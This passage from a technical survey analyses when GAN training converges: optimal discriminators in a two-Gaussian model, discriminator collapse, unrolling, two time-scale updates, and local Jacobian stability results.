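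$$V = P_{\mu^*}(A) - P_{\hat\mu}(A),$$

the probability that a data point falls in $A$ minus the probability that a generated point does.

This is the formula with $f(t) = t$, as in the Wasserstein loss, but the scores are 0 or 1, so the maximum of $V$ over all sets $A$ is the total variation distance. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

Two intervals are enough to reach that maximum. Let $F(x)$ be the density of the data at $x$ minus the density of the generated samples. The best set contains exactly the points where $F$ is positive, so its shape depends on how often $F$ changes sign. $F$ is a sum of four Gaussian bells of equal width, two positive and two negative. If the bells were very narrow, $F$ would change sign once between neighbours of opposite sign and not at all between neighbours of the same sign, which allows at most three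 changes. To get back to the true width, Li and colleagues blur $F$ with a further Gaussian, and a 1984 theorem of Hummel and Gidas shows that such blurring never adds zeros. Three zeros cut the line into four pieces of alternating sign, so $F$ is positive on at most two of them. (A piece can extend to infinity.)

If the true means are $-0.5$ and $0.5$ and the generated means are $-1$ and $1$, the generated samples are too spread out. The data are therefore denser in the middle, and the best discriminator is the single interval from about $-1.11$ to $1.11$. Its value, which equals the total variation distance, is about 0.15. If both generated means were close to zero instead, the data would be denser in the two tails, and the best discriminator would consist of two half-lines.

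The generator's step has a simple form. Write $\varphi$ for the density of a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Then

$$\hat\mu_i \leftarrow \hat\mu_i + \frac{h}{2}\sum_j\left[\varphi(\ell_j - \hat\mu_i) - \varphi(r_j - \hat\mu_i)\right].$$

Each endpoint pulls the generated mean in the direction its interval extends from that endpoint, and the pull decays as a Gaussian function of the distance between the endpoint and the mean. In the example, the generated mean at $1$ is close to the right endpoint $1.11$, which pulls it left, towards the true mean at $0.5$.

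### The convergence theorem

Theorem 4.1 takes a small $\delta > 0$ and a bound $C$. It requires that

- the true means and the initial generated means all lie between $-C$ and $C$;
- the two true means are at least $\delta$ apart, and so are the two initial generated means.

With a suitable step size, training with an optimal discriminator then brings the total variation distance down to $\delta$ or less. The step size is polynomial in $\delta$ and $e^{-C^2}$, and the number of steps is polynomial in $1/\delta$ and $e^{C^2}$. (The theorem as printed has $e^{-C^2}$ in both bounds, but the proof gives a number of steps that grows with $C$.)

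The generated means must start apart because equal means receive equal gradients and so stay equal. The line $\hat\mu_1 = \hat\mu_2$ plays the same role as the line $a = 0$ in the scaling example.

The bound $C$ matters because the generator's gradient can be tiny even when the discriminator is optimal. This is clearest in the simpler case of one Gaussian against another, where the optimal discriminator is the half-line that starts midway between the two means and extends towards the data. At distance $d$ from the target, the generator moves at speed $\varphi(d/2)$, which is about 0.35 at $d = 1$ and 0.0000015 at $d = 10$.

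### How the proof works

Total variation distance is neither convex nor smooth as a function of the generated means, so the usual theorems about gradient descent do not apply. Li and colleagues use a weaker condition. Suppose that along the whole step from $\theta$ to $\theta' = \theta - h\nabla M(\theta)$, the gradient differs from its starting value by at most a fraction $c < 1$ of that value's length. Integrating the gradient along the step gives

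$$M(\theta') - M(\theta) \le -h(1-c)\,\|\nabla M(\theta)\|^2.$$

Every step therefore makes real progress as long as the gradient is not too small and does not change too much within the step.

The lower bound on the gradient follows from a case analysis of the order of the four means. If each generated mean lies to the right of the corresponding true mean, $F$ is negative everywhere beyond $\hat\mu_2$, so all the discriminator's endpoints lie to the left of $\hat\mu_2$ and pull it left. If the generated means lie outside the true ones, the best discriminator is a single interval that covers both true means. When both generated means also fall inside this interval, the pull on a mean decreases steadily from the interval's left end to its right end, so it can be zero at only one position. Two generated means some distance apart cannot both be at that position, so at least one has a sizeable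 gradient. The case with the generated means between the true ones is the same with the signs reversed.

To prove the smoothness bound, Li and colleagues track how the endpoints, which are the zeros of $F$, move when the generator changes. If the peak of $F$ just touches zero from below, raising $F$ by $\varepsilon$ opens a new interval whose width is proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$. The discriminator's parameters jump at that moment, but a very narrow interval contributes little to the generator's gradient because the contributions of its two ends nearly cancel. The proof shows that at every relevant point either $F$ or one of its first three derivatives exceeds a known bound. $F$ therefore cannot stay close to zero over a long stretch, and a short generator step can flip its sign only on short stretches. As a result, the gradient changes by at most half its length in a sufficiently short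 step. This is weaker than the usual smoothness condition, in which the change is proportional to the length of the step, but it is enough for the progress inequality.

Both bounds assume that the generated means stay apart and bounded, so the proof has to show that they do. The means could only collapse together if they were already close. If they are close together between the true means, the endpoints pull them apart. For example, with true means of $\pm 0.5$ and generated means near zero, the gap grows by about 7% per step at $h = 0.3$. If they are close together outside the true means, both move in the same direction, but the one in front is nearer to the endpoint and moves faster, so the gap also widens. The generated means stay bounded because, when one is far beyond all the data, every relevant endpoint is on its inner side and pulls it back.

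Total variation distance starts at 1 or less and falls by at least a fixed amount per step until the generated means are close to the true ones, so the number of steps is bounded. Once the means are close, the steps are too short to carry them far away again, but they need not settle completely. With one Gaussian, the generator's speed near the target tends to 0.40 instead of zero, so at a fixed step size it keeps crossing the target. The theorem therefore guarantees an accuracy $\delta$ for a step size chosen according to $\delta$. The training procedure in the theorem also adds a tiny amount of random noise to the generator to avoid exceptional points where the gradient does not exist.

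### Unrolled discriminators

Finding the best discriminator at every step is impractical for neural networks, so Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016), in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, let the generator anticipate a few discriminator steps. Let $\psi^K(\theta, \psi)$ be the parameters that the discriminator would reach from $\psi$ after $K$ gradient steps against the current generator. The generator then descends

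$$V_K(\theta, \psi) = V\left(\theta, \psi^K(\theta, \psi)\right),$$

while the discriminator itself takes a single ordinary step. $K = 0$ is standard training, and as $K$ grows, $V_K$ approaches $M$ if the gradient steps find the best discriminator.

Unrolling differs from giving the discriminator more steps because the gradient of $V_K$ contains an extra term for how the discriminator's future parameters would change if the generator moved. Metz and colleagues argue that this term discourages mode collapse, because it makes the generator's update reflect how the discriminator would soon lower the score of an overproduced sample. The term is absent at $K = 0$ and vanishes when the discriminator reaches its optimum.

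The scaling example with the Wasserstein loss shows the effect of the extra term. With one unrolled step of size $\eta$, the generator's objective becomes

$$V_1 = \tfrac13 w(1-a^2) + \tfrac{\eta}{9}(1-a^2)^2.$$

Let $H$ be the quantity from the previous section that stays constant on the orbits of ordinary training. In the limit of small training steps, it now changes at the rate

$$\dot H = -\tfrac{2\eta}{9}(1-a^2)^2.$$

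The orbits therefore shrink, and training converges to $1$ or $-1$ from every starting point with $a \neq 0$. If the generator's update uses the anticipated discriminator but omits the extra term, $\dot H$ is half as large, so in this example the term doubles the damping.

Experiments with small networks gave similar results. On eight Gaussians arranged in a circle, Metz and colleagues found that a standard GAN moved from cluster to cluster, while a GAN with ten unrolled steps spread out and matched the data. They also built a dataset with 1,000 modes by stacking three handwritten digits in each image. With a discriminator a quarter of the generator's size, the average number of modes covered rose from 31 without unrolling to 327 with ten steps. With a discriminator half the generator's size, it rose from 628 to 817, although a single unrolled step lowered it to 524.

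### Gradient steps against the optimal discriminator

Li and colleagues trained their two-Gaussian GAN in three ways: with ordinary simultaneous steps, with five unrolled steps and with the optimal discriminator. They fixed the true means at $-0.5$ and $0.5$ and started the generator's means from a grid on which each ranged from $-1$ to $1$. At every grid point they drew 120 random sets of discriminator intervals, trained for 3,000 steps of size 0.3, and counted a run as successful if the final total variation distance was below 0.1.

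Training with the optimal discriminator succeeded from every starting point on the grid with unequal means, as the theorem predicts. Ordinary training failed more often than not, and unrolling succeeded more often but still failed frequently. Li and colleagues show one run that oscillates wildly before the two generated means merge, and another in which the gradients vanish while the means are still wrong. They also report that ordinary training often fails when the discriminator takes many more steps than the generator.

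A completely collapsed generator, with both means at zero, would count as a success under the stated threshold, because its total variation distance from these data is only about 0.058. Yet Li and colleagues report failure from all equal starting means. The formulas in their appendix omit the mixture weights of $1/2$, which would double the distance to 0.116. If their code also omitted them, the effective threshold was 0.05, which is stricter than the one they describe.

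Their evidence that gradient steps fail comes from simulation rather than proof. They also found a mechanism behind many of the failures, which they call discriminator collapse.

### Discriminator collapse

In their example, the true means are $-2$ and $2$, the generated means are $-1$ and $2.5$, and the discriminator's left interval starts at $[-1, 0.2]$. The data are denser than the generated samples below $-1.50$ and between $0.66$ and $2.24$. The best discriminator is therefore

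$$(-\infty, -1.50] \cup [0.66, 2.24],$$

with a value of about 0.24. The left interval starts in the region between these two pieces, where $F$ is negative.

Gradient ascent can change $V$ only by moving the endpoints, and the derivative of $V$ is $F(r)$ with respect to $r$ and $-F(\ell)$ with respect to $\ell$. $F$ is about $-0.077$ at the left endpoint, which therefore moves right, and about $-0.054$ at the right endpoint, which moves left. If the generator stays fixed, the endpoints meet and the interval vanishes after about 23 steps of size 0.3. The interval would raise $V$ far more if it were below $-1.50$, but to get there it would have to grow through a region that lowers $V$.

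The right interval settles at its best position, $[0.66, 2.24]$. Its printed starting point, $[-1, 2.5]$, overlaps the left interval and must be a misprint, but it leads to the same final position. The value of the discriminator is now only about 0.05 instead of 0.24, and the discriminator also pushes one of the generated means the wrong way. Against the best discriminator, the generated mean at $-1$ would move left at about 0.13, towards the true mean at $-2$. Without the left interval, it moves right at about 0.05. The generated mean at $2.5$ moves left in both cases. Both generated means now move towards the same data mode, so the collapse of the discriminator causes the generator to collapse too.

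A single interval that has collapsed to zero width can reopen. If the generator moves so that $F$ becomes positive where the interval vanished, the gradients push its endpoints apart again. Li and colleagues' claim that an interval of zero width can never open again holds only once both intervals have collapsed, as happens at the end of their example. The discriminator then gives the generator no gradient, so the generator stops, $F$ stops changing, and neither interval can reopen.

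The example also shows why extra discriminator steps and unrolling help so little. Both follow the same local gradient as ordinary training, which here leads to a poor local optimum. In the scaling example, $V$ is concave in $w$, so repeated gradient steps find the best discriminator whenever one exists, but here $V$ is not concave in the endpoints of the intervals. The comparison is therefore more about global versus local search than about the number of discriminator steps.

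It is uncertain how far this carries over to neural networks. Their training problem is not concave either, but a network with smooth scores receives a gradient from every sample, whereas an interval's gradient depends only on the densities at its two ends. The problem is not specific to $V$. When Li and colleagues replaced $V$ with its absolute value, which has the same maximum, gradient steps succeeded more often but still failed in many runs, again with collapsed intervals.

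### When the best discriminator is out of reach

Li and colleagues can compute the best discriminator because they know the density of the data. They only need to find the zeros of $F$, of which there are at most three, and this is easy in one dimension. A real GAN is trained only on samples. For this model, using samples instead of the density makes little difference, because the discriminator is defined by just four endpoints. With 10,000 data points, a standard bound on empirical distributions implies that, with 95% probability, the estimated value of every two-interval discriminator is within about 0.055 of its true value.

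*Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) shows that the Jensen–Shannon divergence between a Gaussian distribution and a finite sample from it is $\log 2$, the largest possible value, however big the sample is. An unrestricted discriminator can tell the two apart by memorising the sample points. On a finite dataset, the best unrestricted discriminator would therefore classify even a perfect generator's output as fake.

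A discriminator with $p$ parameters avoids this. Arora and colleagues prove that its estimates are accurate to within $\varepsilon$ once the number of samples is somewhat larger than $p/\varepsilon^2$. By the same argument, however, such a discriminator can hardly distinguish the data distribution from one that contains only about that many distinct samples, so a generator can bring $M$ close to its minimum while leaving out most of the data's variety. This cannot happen in Li and colleagues' model, because the best pair of intervals always attains the full total variation distance.

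Some GANs have no best discriminator. In the scaling example with the Wasserstein loss, $V = \tfrac13 w(1-a^2)$ grows without limit in $w$ unless $a = \pm1$. The logistic loss also has no best discriminator if the data and the generated samples do not overlap, since the discriminator can always increase $V$ by making its scores more extreme. The Jensen–Shannon divergence then stays at $\log 2$ when the generator moves slightly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the generator may get weak or unstable gradients when the distributions are separated. Gaussians overlap everywhere, so Li and colleagues' model avoids the problem in principle, although the speed of 0.0000015 at a distance of 10 is nearly zero.

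The best discriminator can also exist but jump. Restricting $w$ to values between $-1$ and $1$ in the scaling example makes the best choice $w = 1$ for $|a| < 1$ and $w = -1$ for $|a| > 1$, and the function to minimise becomes

$$M(a) = \tfrac13\,|1 - a^2|.$$

An exactly optimal discriminator switches sign as soon as the generator passes $a = 1$, which pushes the generator back. A discriminator trained by gradient steps must first move all the way from $1$ to $-1$, and its gradient is close to zero just when it has to reverse. Training therefore overshoots, although descent on $M$ would not.

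Kodali and colleagues go further and call the assumption unrealistic. In their view, GAN training minimises a divergence only if the discriminator is optimal at every step, so theories that assume this have little to do with actual training. The two-Gaussian experiment supports their view, because both kinds of training had the same objective and starting means, but only training with the optimal discriminator reliably reduced the distance.

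### When both players respond optimally

An optimal discriminator helps only if the generator moves slowly. Arora and colleagues show what can happen if the generator also jumps to its best response. Their data are three equally likely points on a circle, at the angles $0$, $2\pi/3$ and $4\pi/3$. In the simpler of their two examples, the generator produces a single point, and the discriminator is a narrow bump that can be placed anywhere on the circle. The discriminator moves its bump to a data point far from the generated one, the generator jumps to the top of the bump, and the discriminator moves on. This cycle never ends, although a generator that produces only one point could not have matched the three data points in any case.

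The other example is realisable because the generator now has three points and could reproduce the data exactly. The discriminator is an average of three bumps. Suppose all the generated points start at angle $0$. A bump there covers a third of the data and all of the generated samples, so its net value is $-2/3$, while a bump at either of the other two data points has value $+1/3$. All three bumps therefore go to the two uncovered points, and one of these receives at least two bumps. The generator's best response is to move all three of its points to the one with more bumps, and the discriminator then moves its bumps away from it. Arora and colleagues prove that the generated points stay together forever and jump to a different data point in every round.

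Whenever the discriminator has a single highest point, the generator's best response puts all its samples there, so the points would merge after the first round even if they started apart. That response is optimal only against the current discriminator, which then changes. In Li and colleagues' dynamics, the generator takes a short step instead, and the discriminator is still nearly optimal afterwards, so $M$ decreases.

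Small generator steps would stop the jumping in the circle example, but training would hardly move from its collapsed start. Every bump is a third of the circle away from the generated points, so the generator's gradient is of the order of $10^{-18}$ even with an optimal discriminator for that start.

### A faster discriminator in place of an optimal one

If the generator moves slowly enough, the discriminator may be able to keep up by gradient steps alone. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) turns this idea into a training rule with separate learning rates, $\alpha_n$ for the generator and $\beta_n$ for the discriminator at step $n$. Both must have an infinite sum and a finite sum of squares, and the ratio $\alpha_n/\beta_n$ must tend to zero. For example, $\alpha_n = 1/n$ and $\beta_n = 1/n^{0.6}$ satisfy these conditions, and by step 10,000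 the generator's rate is about 2.5% of the discriminator's.

The convergence theorem is due to Borkar (1997), and Heusel and colleagues apply it to GANs with gradients estimated from random batches. Its central assumption has two parts:

- for every fixed generator $\theta$, gradient training of the discriminator settles at some $\lambda(\theta)$, and $\lambda$ changes at a bounded rate as $\theta$ moves;
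- gradient training of the generator against $\lambda(\theta)$ settles at some $\theta^*$.

If the gradients also change at a bounded rate, the noise has bounded variance and the parameters stay bounded, training converges with probability 1 to $\theta^*$ and $\lambda(\theta^*)$. Heusel and colleagues point out that the gradient condition excludes networks with ReLU activations. They also note that with equal learning rates, one can prove only that training keeps returning to a neighbourhood of the solution, which may be very large.

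The theorem answers the objection that nobody trains an optimal discriminator, because it transfers convergence from optimal-discriminator dynamics to ordinary gradient steps. But it assumes that the optimal-discriminator dynamics converge, which still has to be proved for each particular GAN, as Li and colleagues did for theirs. Borkar's original version requires $\lambda(\theta)$ and $\theta^*$ to be global attractors. Heusel and colleagues use a later extension to local attractors, so they conclude that training converges to a local Nash equilibrium.

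Requiring $\lambda$ to be continuous is a serious restriction. In the scaling example with the Wasserstein loss, the discriminator does not converge when $a \neq \pm1$, so $\lambda$ does not exist. If $w$ is restricted to $[-1, 1]$, $\lambda$ exists but jumps at $a = \pm1$, where training should end. Mescheder and colleagues point out that a GAN with all its data at a single point also violates the assumption, and faster discriminator updates did not make it converge in their experiments.

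Heusel and colleagues suggest weight decay, a penalty on the size of the weights, to make the discriminator settle. In the scaling example with the Wasserstein loss, the penalty $\tfrac{\delta}{2}w^2$, which already makes ordinary training converge there, lets the discriminator settle at

$$\lambda(a) = \frac{1 - a^2}{3\delta},$$

which exists for every $a$ and has no jump at $a = \pm1$.

However, a penalty cannot guarantee that the discriminator settles at its global optimum. In the two-Gaussian GAN, suppose that both intervals have collapsed at points where $F$ is negative. Reopening either interval slightly would lower $V$, and the generator cannot change $V$, so neither player can gain by a small change. The pair is therefore at a local Nash equilibrium, even though the generated means may be far from the true ones, and a faster discriminator would only reach it sooner.

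## Local convergence and the conditions under which GANs have it

Most of the global guarantees so far require either a special model or a better discriminator than gradient steps produce. Local convergence is easier to prove because any smooth training rule is approximately linear near an equilibrium, and the eigenvalues of one matrix determine how a linear system behaves.

### The Jacobian test

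In the limit of small steps, the parameters $\omega$ of both players follow the field $v$, and near an equilibrium $\omega^*$

$$\dot\omega = A\,(\omega - \omega^*) + r(\omega).$$

Here $A$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of $v$ at $\omega^*$, and the remainder $r$ is at most of the order of the squared distance to $\omega^*$. (Since $v = -F$, $A$ is the negative of the matrix $J$ in the sections on monotonicity.)

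Without the remainder, each eigenvalue $\lambda$ of $A$ contributes a motion that changes like $e^{\lambda t}$. The real part of $\lambda$ makes the motion grow or decay, and the imaginary part makes it rotate. The linearisation theorem, which Nagarajan and Kolter take from the standard theory of differential equations, carries this over to the full dynamics:

- if every eigenvalue has a negative real part, the equilibrium is exponentially stable;
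- if some eigenvalue has a positive real part, it is unstable;
- if the largest real part is zero, the test gives no answer.

When all eigenvalues of the Jacobian have negative real parts, the linear part shrinks some quadratic measure of distance to the equilibrium at a rate proportional to the squared distance. The remainder changes this measure at a rate of at most the order of the cubed distance, so the measure still falls near the equilibrium. When the largest real part is zero, convergence depends on the remainder. For example, $\dot x = -x^3$ and $\dot x = x^3$ both have the Jacobian 0 at $x = 0$, but only the first converges to 0.

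A simultaneous step of size $h$ multiplies the part of the error that belongs to $\lambda$ by $1 + h\lambda$. Training converges locally if $|1 + h\lambda| < 1$ for every eigenvalue, which is the same as

$$h < \frac{-2\,\mathrm{Re}\,\lambda}{|\lambda|^2}.$$

If all eigenvalues have negative real parts, training converges locally for a small enough step size $h$, but the rotation caused by imaginary parts can make the required $h$ very small. The eigenvalue $-0.1$ allows any $h$ below 20, while the pair $-0.1 \pm i$ requires $h$ below about 0.2.

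### The scaling example at its equilibrium

In the scaling example, training follows

$$\dot a = 2aw\,\mathbb{E}\left[z^2 f'(-wa^2z^2)\right], \qquad \dot w = \mathbb{E}\left[x^2 f'(wx^2)\right] - a^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[z^2 f'(-wa^2z^2)\right].$$

The averages of $z^2$ and $z^4$ are $1/3$ and $1/5$, so differentiating at $a = 1$, $w = 0$ gives

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \tfrac23 f'(0) \\ -\tfrac23 f'(0) & \tfrac25 f''(0) \end{pmatrix}.$$

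With the logistic loss, the off-diagonal entries are $\pm 1/3$ and the last entry is $-1/10$. The eigenvalues are about $-0.05 \pm 0.33i$, so training spirals into the equilibrium. Each turn takes about 19 units of training time and reduces the distance to the equilibrium to roughly 39% of its previous value. Simultaneous training converges locally for step sizes $h < 0.9$. Its best step size is 0.45, which multiplies the distance by about 0.989 per step in the long run, so a tenfold reduction takes about 200 steps. Alternating training needs about 100 steps for the same reduction at the same $h$, and it converges locally for step sizes up to about 5.2.

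With the Wasserstein loss, $f''(0) = 0$ and the eigenvalues are $\pm 0.67i$. The eigenvalue test is therefore inconclusive in the limit of small steps, but training circles the equilibrium in that limit because the quantity $H$ from an earlier section is constant. For finite steps, $|1 + h\lambda| = \sqrt{1 + 4h^2/9}$, which exceeds 1 for every $h$, so simultaneous training spirals outwards. Nagarajan and Kolter prove that a Wasserstein GAN with Gaussian data also has closed orbits arbitrarily close to its equilibrium, in any number of dimensions.

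The two losses differ in the same way as a spring with friction differs from one without. Let $e = a - 1$ be the generator's error. Near the equilibrium the logistic loss gives $\dot e = w/3$, and eliminating $w$ leaves

$$\ddot e = -\tfrac19\,e - \tfrac1{10}\,\dot e.$$

The generator's error corresponds to the position of a weight on a spring, and the discriminator's parameter corresponds to the weight's velocity. The coupling between the players acts as the spring force, and the discriminator's curvature acts as friction.

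### Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem

Theorem 3.1 of Nagarajan and Kolter extends this result to GANs with any number of parameters. It states that simultaneous training is locally exponentially stable, in the limit of small steps, if four assumptions hold at the equilibrium and at all other equilibria close to it:

1. The generator reproduces the data distribution, and the discriminator gives every data point a score of zero.
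2. The loss satisfies $f''(0) < 0$ and $f'(0) \neq 0$.
3. The two functions
$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\left[D_\psi(x)^2\right] \quad\text{and}\quad \left\|\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\left[\nabla_\psi D(x)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[\nabla_\psi D(x)\right]\right\|^2$$
have enough curvature. Along every straight line through the equilibrium, each either has a positive second derivative there or is constant nearby.
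4. All generators close to the equilibrium have the same support as the data, meaning that they can produce values in exactly the same region.

The logistic loss satisfies the second assumption, but the Wasserstein loss does not. The first function in the third assumption depends on the discriminator's parameters and measures how far its scores are from zero. The second function depends on the generator's parameters $\theta$, with the gradients taken at the equilibrium discriminator, and is proportional to the squared size of that discriminator's update. The assumption about this second function replaces convexity in the generator's parameters, which fails even in simple GANs. The theorem allows directions in which either function stays constant, because they lead to equivalent equilibria. It excludes functions like $x^4$, which are not constant but have a second derivative of zero at the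 minimum.

The scaling example violates the fourth assumption, because a generator with $a = 1.01$ produces values outside $[-1, 1]$. The relaxed version, which asks instead for a zero score on the samples of nearby generators, covers it. It also requires the average of $D^2$ over those samples to have the same flat directions as the average over the data. Here the average is $a^4w^2/5$, which curves upwards in $w$ for every $a$ near 1, so there are no flat directions. The second function in the third assumption is $(1-a^2)^2/9$, which has second derivative $8/9$ at $a = 1$. (The next section treats a GAN that violates even the relaxed version.)

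### Why the discriminator's curvature is enough

Under these assumptions the Jacobian has the form

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & P^\top \\ -P & -Q \end{pmatrix},$$

with the generator's parameters first and

$$Q = -2f''(0)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\left[\nabla_\psi D\,\nabla_\psi D^\top\right], \qquad P = f'(0)\,\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\,\mathbb{E}_\theta\left[\nabla_\psi D\right].$$

$Q$ is the curvature of the loss in the discriminator's parameters, and $P$ is the coupling between the discriminator and the generator. The top left block is zero because the loss has no curvature in the generator's parameters when the discriminator is zero.

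Suppose first that there are no flat directions, and measure $\theta$ and $\psi$ from the equilibrium. The linearised training is

$$\dot\theta = P^\top\psi, \qquad \dot\psi = -P\theta - Q\psi,$$

and the coupling terms cancel in the rate of change of the squared distance:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\tfrac12\left(\|\theta\|^2 + \|\psi\|^2\right) = -\psi^\top Q\psi.$$

The distance falls whenever $\psi \neq 0$. If $\psi = 0$ and the generator is still wrong, the distance is momentarily constant, but $\dot\psi = -P\theta$ is not zero because $P$ has full column rank. The generator's error therefore moves the discriminator away from zero, and the discriminator's curvature then reduces the distance again.

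Full column rank means every change in the generator's parameters changes the discriminator's gradient to first order. The discriminator therefore needs at least as many parameters as the generator, not counting redundant ones.

When there are flat directions, the distance to the family of equivalent equilibria shrinks exponentially, and training drifts along the family at a speed at most proportional to that distance. The total drift is therefore finite, and a run that starts close enough never leaves the region where the argument holds.

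The third assumption allows only families of equilibria that form straight lines or flat surfaces. Nagarajan and Kolter apply the theorem to a GAN that learns an $n$-dimensional Gaussian, with $G(z) = Bz + b$ for a matrix $B$ and a quadratic discriminator. The theorem applies in one dimension. In two or more, rotating the noise before multiplying it by $B$ leaves the generated distribution unchanged, so the equilibria form a curved family and the assumption fails. Nagarajan and Kolter overlook these rotations in their proof, but their conclusion still holds because a smooth change of coordinates straightens the family and the drift argument then applies. Networks with ReLU activations also have curved families, because one can scale up the weights of one layer and scale down those of the next without changing the output.

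A second version of the theorem drops the requirement that the generator match the data, provided that the discriminator is linear in its parameters and gives both data and samples a score of zero. The generator then only has to match the averages that the discriminator can compare, which may be very few. For example, suppose the data are uniform on $[-1, 1]$, the discriminator is $D(x) = wx^2$, and the generator places all its samples at a single point $b$. At $b = 1/\sqrt3 \approx 0.58$, the samples have the same mean square as the data. With the logistic loss, the eigenvalues at this equilibrium are about $-0.04 \pm 0.58i$. Their real parts are negative, so training converges locally to this equilibrium even though the generator has collapsed to one point.

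### How fast training converges

The theorem also bounds the speed of convergence. Let $q_{\min}$ be the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of $Q$. Every eigenvalue of $A$ with a nonzero imaginary part has a real part of at most $-q_{\min}/2$. In the scaling example, the real part is exactly $-q_{\min}/2 = -0.05$.

More curvature in the discriminator helps only up to a point. With one parameter per player, coupling $p$ and curvature $q$, the eigenvalues solve

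$$\lambda^2 + q\lambda + p^2 = 0.$$

If $q$ exceeds $2p$, the eigenvalues become real and the rotation stops. For large $q$, the eigenvalue closer to zero is about $-p^2/q$, so more curvature slows training, just as heavy friction slows a spring's return to rest.

The discriminator's learning rate has a similar effect. If it is $\eta$ times the generator's, the real part in the scaling example is $-0.05\eta$ until $\eta \approx 44$, where the rotation stops and the rate is about 2.2. For larger $\eta$, the rate falls towards $10/9$, the rate the previous section found for an optimal discriminator, so an optimal discriminator is not the fastest one here. Convergence is also faster with finite steps, because the generator's largest stable step size stays at 0.9 for every $\eta$ from 1 to 44. At $\eta = 10$ the best factor per step is 0.88, compared with 0.989 at $\eta = 1$. An and Lu recommended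 similar learning rates for both players, but in their games the generator has curvature of its own.

### The Jacobian test and monotonicity

Monotonicity requires that $J + J^\top$ have no negative eigenvalue at any point of a region. The Jacobian test looks at the eigenvalues of $A = -J$ at the equilibrium alone. If $z$ is an eigenvector of length 1 with eigenvalue $\lambda$, and $z^{\mathsf H}$ is its conjugate transpose, then

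$$\mathrm{Re}\,\lambda = -\tfrac12\,z^{\mathsf H}(J + J^\top)\,z.$$

A strongly monotone field therefore passes the test. If a field is only monotone, then by the formula no real part is positive, but some may be zero. For example, the bilinear game $V = \theta\psi$ is monotone on the whole plane but fails the test because its eigenvalues are $\pm i$.

The scaling example with the logistic loss passes the test but is not monotone in any neighbourhood of its equilibrium, because the generator's curvature is negative for small positive $w$. If two training runs start at $w = 0.1$ with slightly different values of $a$ close to 1, the gap between them initially grows at about 3.6% per unit of training time, which could not happen if the example were monotone there. Both runs still reach the equilibrium, and the example passes because the test depends only on long-run behaviour.

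A game can even pass the test where $J + J^\top$ has a negative eigenvalue at the equilibrium itself. The objective

$$V = -\tfrac14\theta^2 + \theta\psi - \tfrac12\psi^2$$

has the eigenvalues $-0.25 \pm 0.66i$ at the origin, so training converges there. But at $\psi = 0$ the generator, which minimises $V$, sits at the maximum of $-\tfrac14\theta^2$. The origin is not a Nash equilibrium, and passing the test does not show that a stationary point is one.

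### What the coupling costs

Without coupling, a generator would never move when the discriminator is zero. But when the steps are finite, strong coupling slows convergence. In the two-parameter case with rotation, the best step size multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by $1 - q^2/(4p^2)$ per step in the long run, so doubling the coupling $p$ roughly quadruples the number of steps needed.

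Liang and Stokes (2019), in *Interaction Matters*, find a similar slowdown when both players have curvature. They assume a neighbourhood of the equilibrium in which $V$ is strictly convex for the generator and strictly concave for the discriminator. Let $\alpha$ be the smallest squared curvature of either player in that neighbourhood, and $\beta$ the largest squared singular value of $J$, which grows with the coupling. Simultaneous training with step size $\sqrt\alpha/\beta$ then gets from distance $r$ to distance $\varepsilon$ in about

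$$\frac{2\beta}{\alpha}\,\log\frac r\varepsilon$$

steps. Unlike the eigenvalue test, this result comes with an explicit step size and a number of steps.

They also show that the slowdown is real and not a weakness of the proof. For

$$V = \tfrac12\theta^2 + c\,\theta\psi - \tfrac12\psi^2,$$

no fixed step size can shrink the squared distance by a factor smaller than $c^2/(1 + c^2)$ per step. With $c = 0$, a single step of size 1 reaches the equilibrium. With $c = 10$, even the best step size needs about 460 steps for a tenfold reduction. In the limit of small steps the distance shrinks like $e^{-t}$ whatever $c$ is, so the whole slowdown comes from having to follow a fast rotation in short steps.

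In bilinear games, the coupling between the players makes convergence possible if one changes the training rule. Liang and Stokes prove exponential convergence for four modified rules. One of them, the optimistic method, steps along twice the current gradient minus the previous one. They show that the number of steps it needs to reach an error $\varepsilon$ grows like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, while the earlier analysis of this rule gave a bound growing faster than $1/\varepsilon^4$.

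Their theorem for plain simultaneous training does not apply to the equilibria in Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem, where the generator has no curvature.

### Curvature in only some directions

Wang and Chizat (2023), in *Local Convergence of Gradient Methods for Min-Max Games*, give an exact condition on the curvature needed for local convergence to a local Nash equilibrium with an invertible Jacobian $J$. They split $J$ into a symmetric part $S$, which contains each player's own curvature, and an antisymmetric part, which contains the coupling between players. On its own, the coupling rotates the parameters in separate planes, at speeds equal to the singular values of the coupling matrix. Every eigenvalue of $A$ has a negative real part exactly when no eigenvector of the antisymmetric part lies in the null space of $S$. This means every plane of rotation must have some curvature, which can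 come from either player.

This almost always happens if there is any curvature at all. For players with equally many parameters and any fixed $S \neq 0$, the condition holds with probability 1 when one draws the coupling matrix at random from a continuous distribution. The exceptions are special alignments, as in

$$V = \theta_1\psi_1 + \theta_2\psi_2 - \tfrac\delta2\,\psi_1^2,$$

which consists of two separate games. The first pair of parameters converges and the second circles forever. Adding a small term $\varepsilon\,\theta_1\psi_2$ mixes the two games. If $\delta$ is much smaller than $\varepsilon$, all four parameters then converge at a rate of about $\delta/4$.

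Architectures are not random matrices, so we can infer little about a particular GAN from a result that holds "almost always". Under the equal-support assumption of Nagarajan and Kolter, however, there is never rotation without curvature. If the objective has no curvature along some direction in the discriminator's parameters, moving in that direction leaves the scores of all data points unchanged to first order. Nearby generators produce values only where the data lie, so they have no coupling to that direction either.

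For such GANs, the more useful result of Wang and Chizat concerns speed. When the coupling is much stronger than the curvature and its singular values are distinct, the convergence rate is approximately

$$\tfrac12\,\min_j\left(u_j^\top V_{\theta\theta}\,u_j - v_j^\top V_{\psi\psi}\,v_j\right),$$

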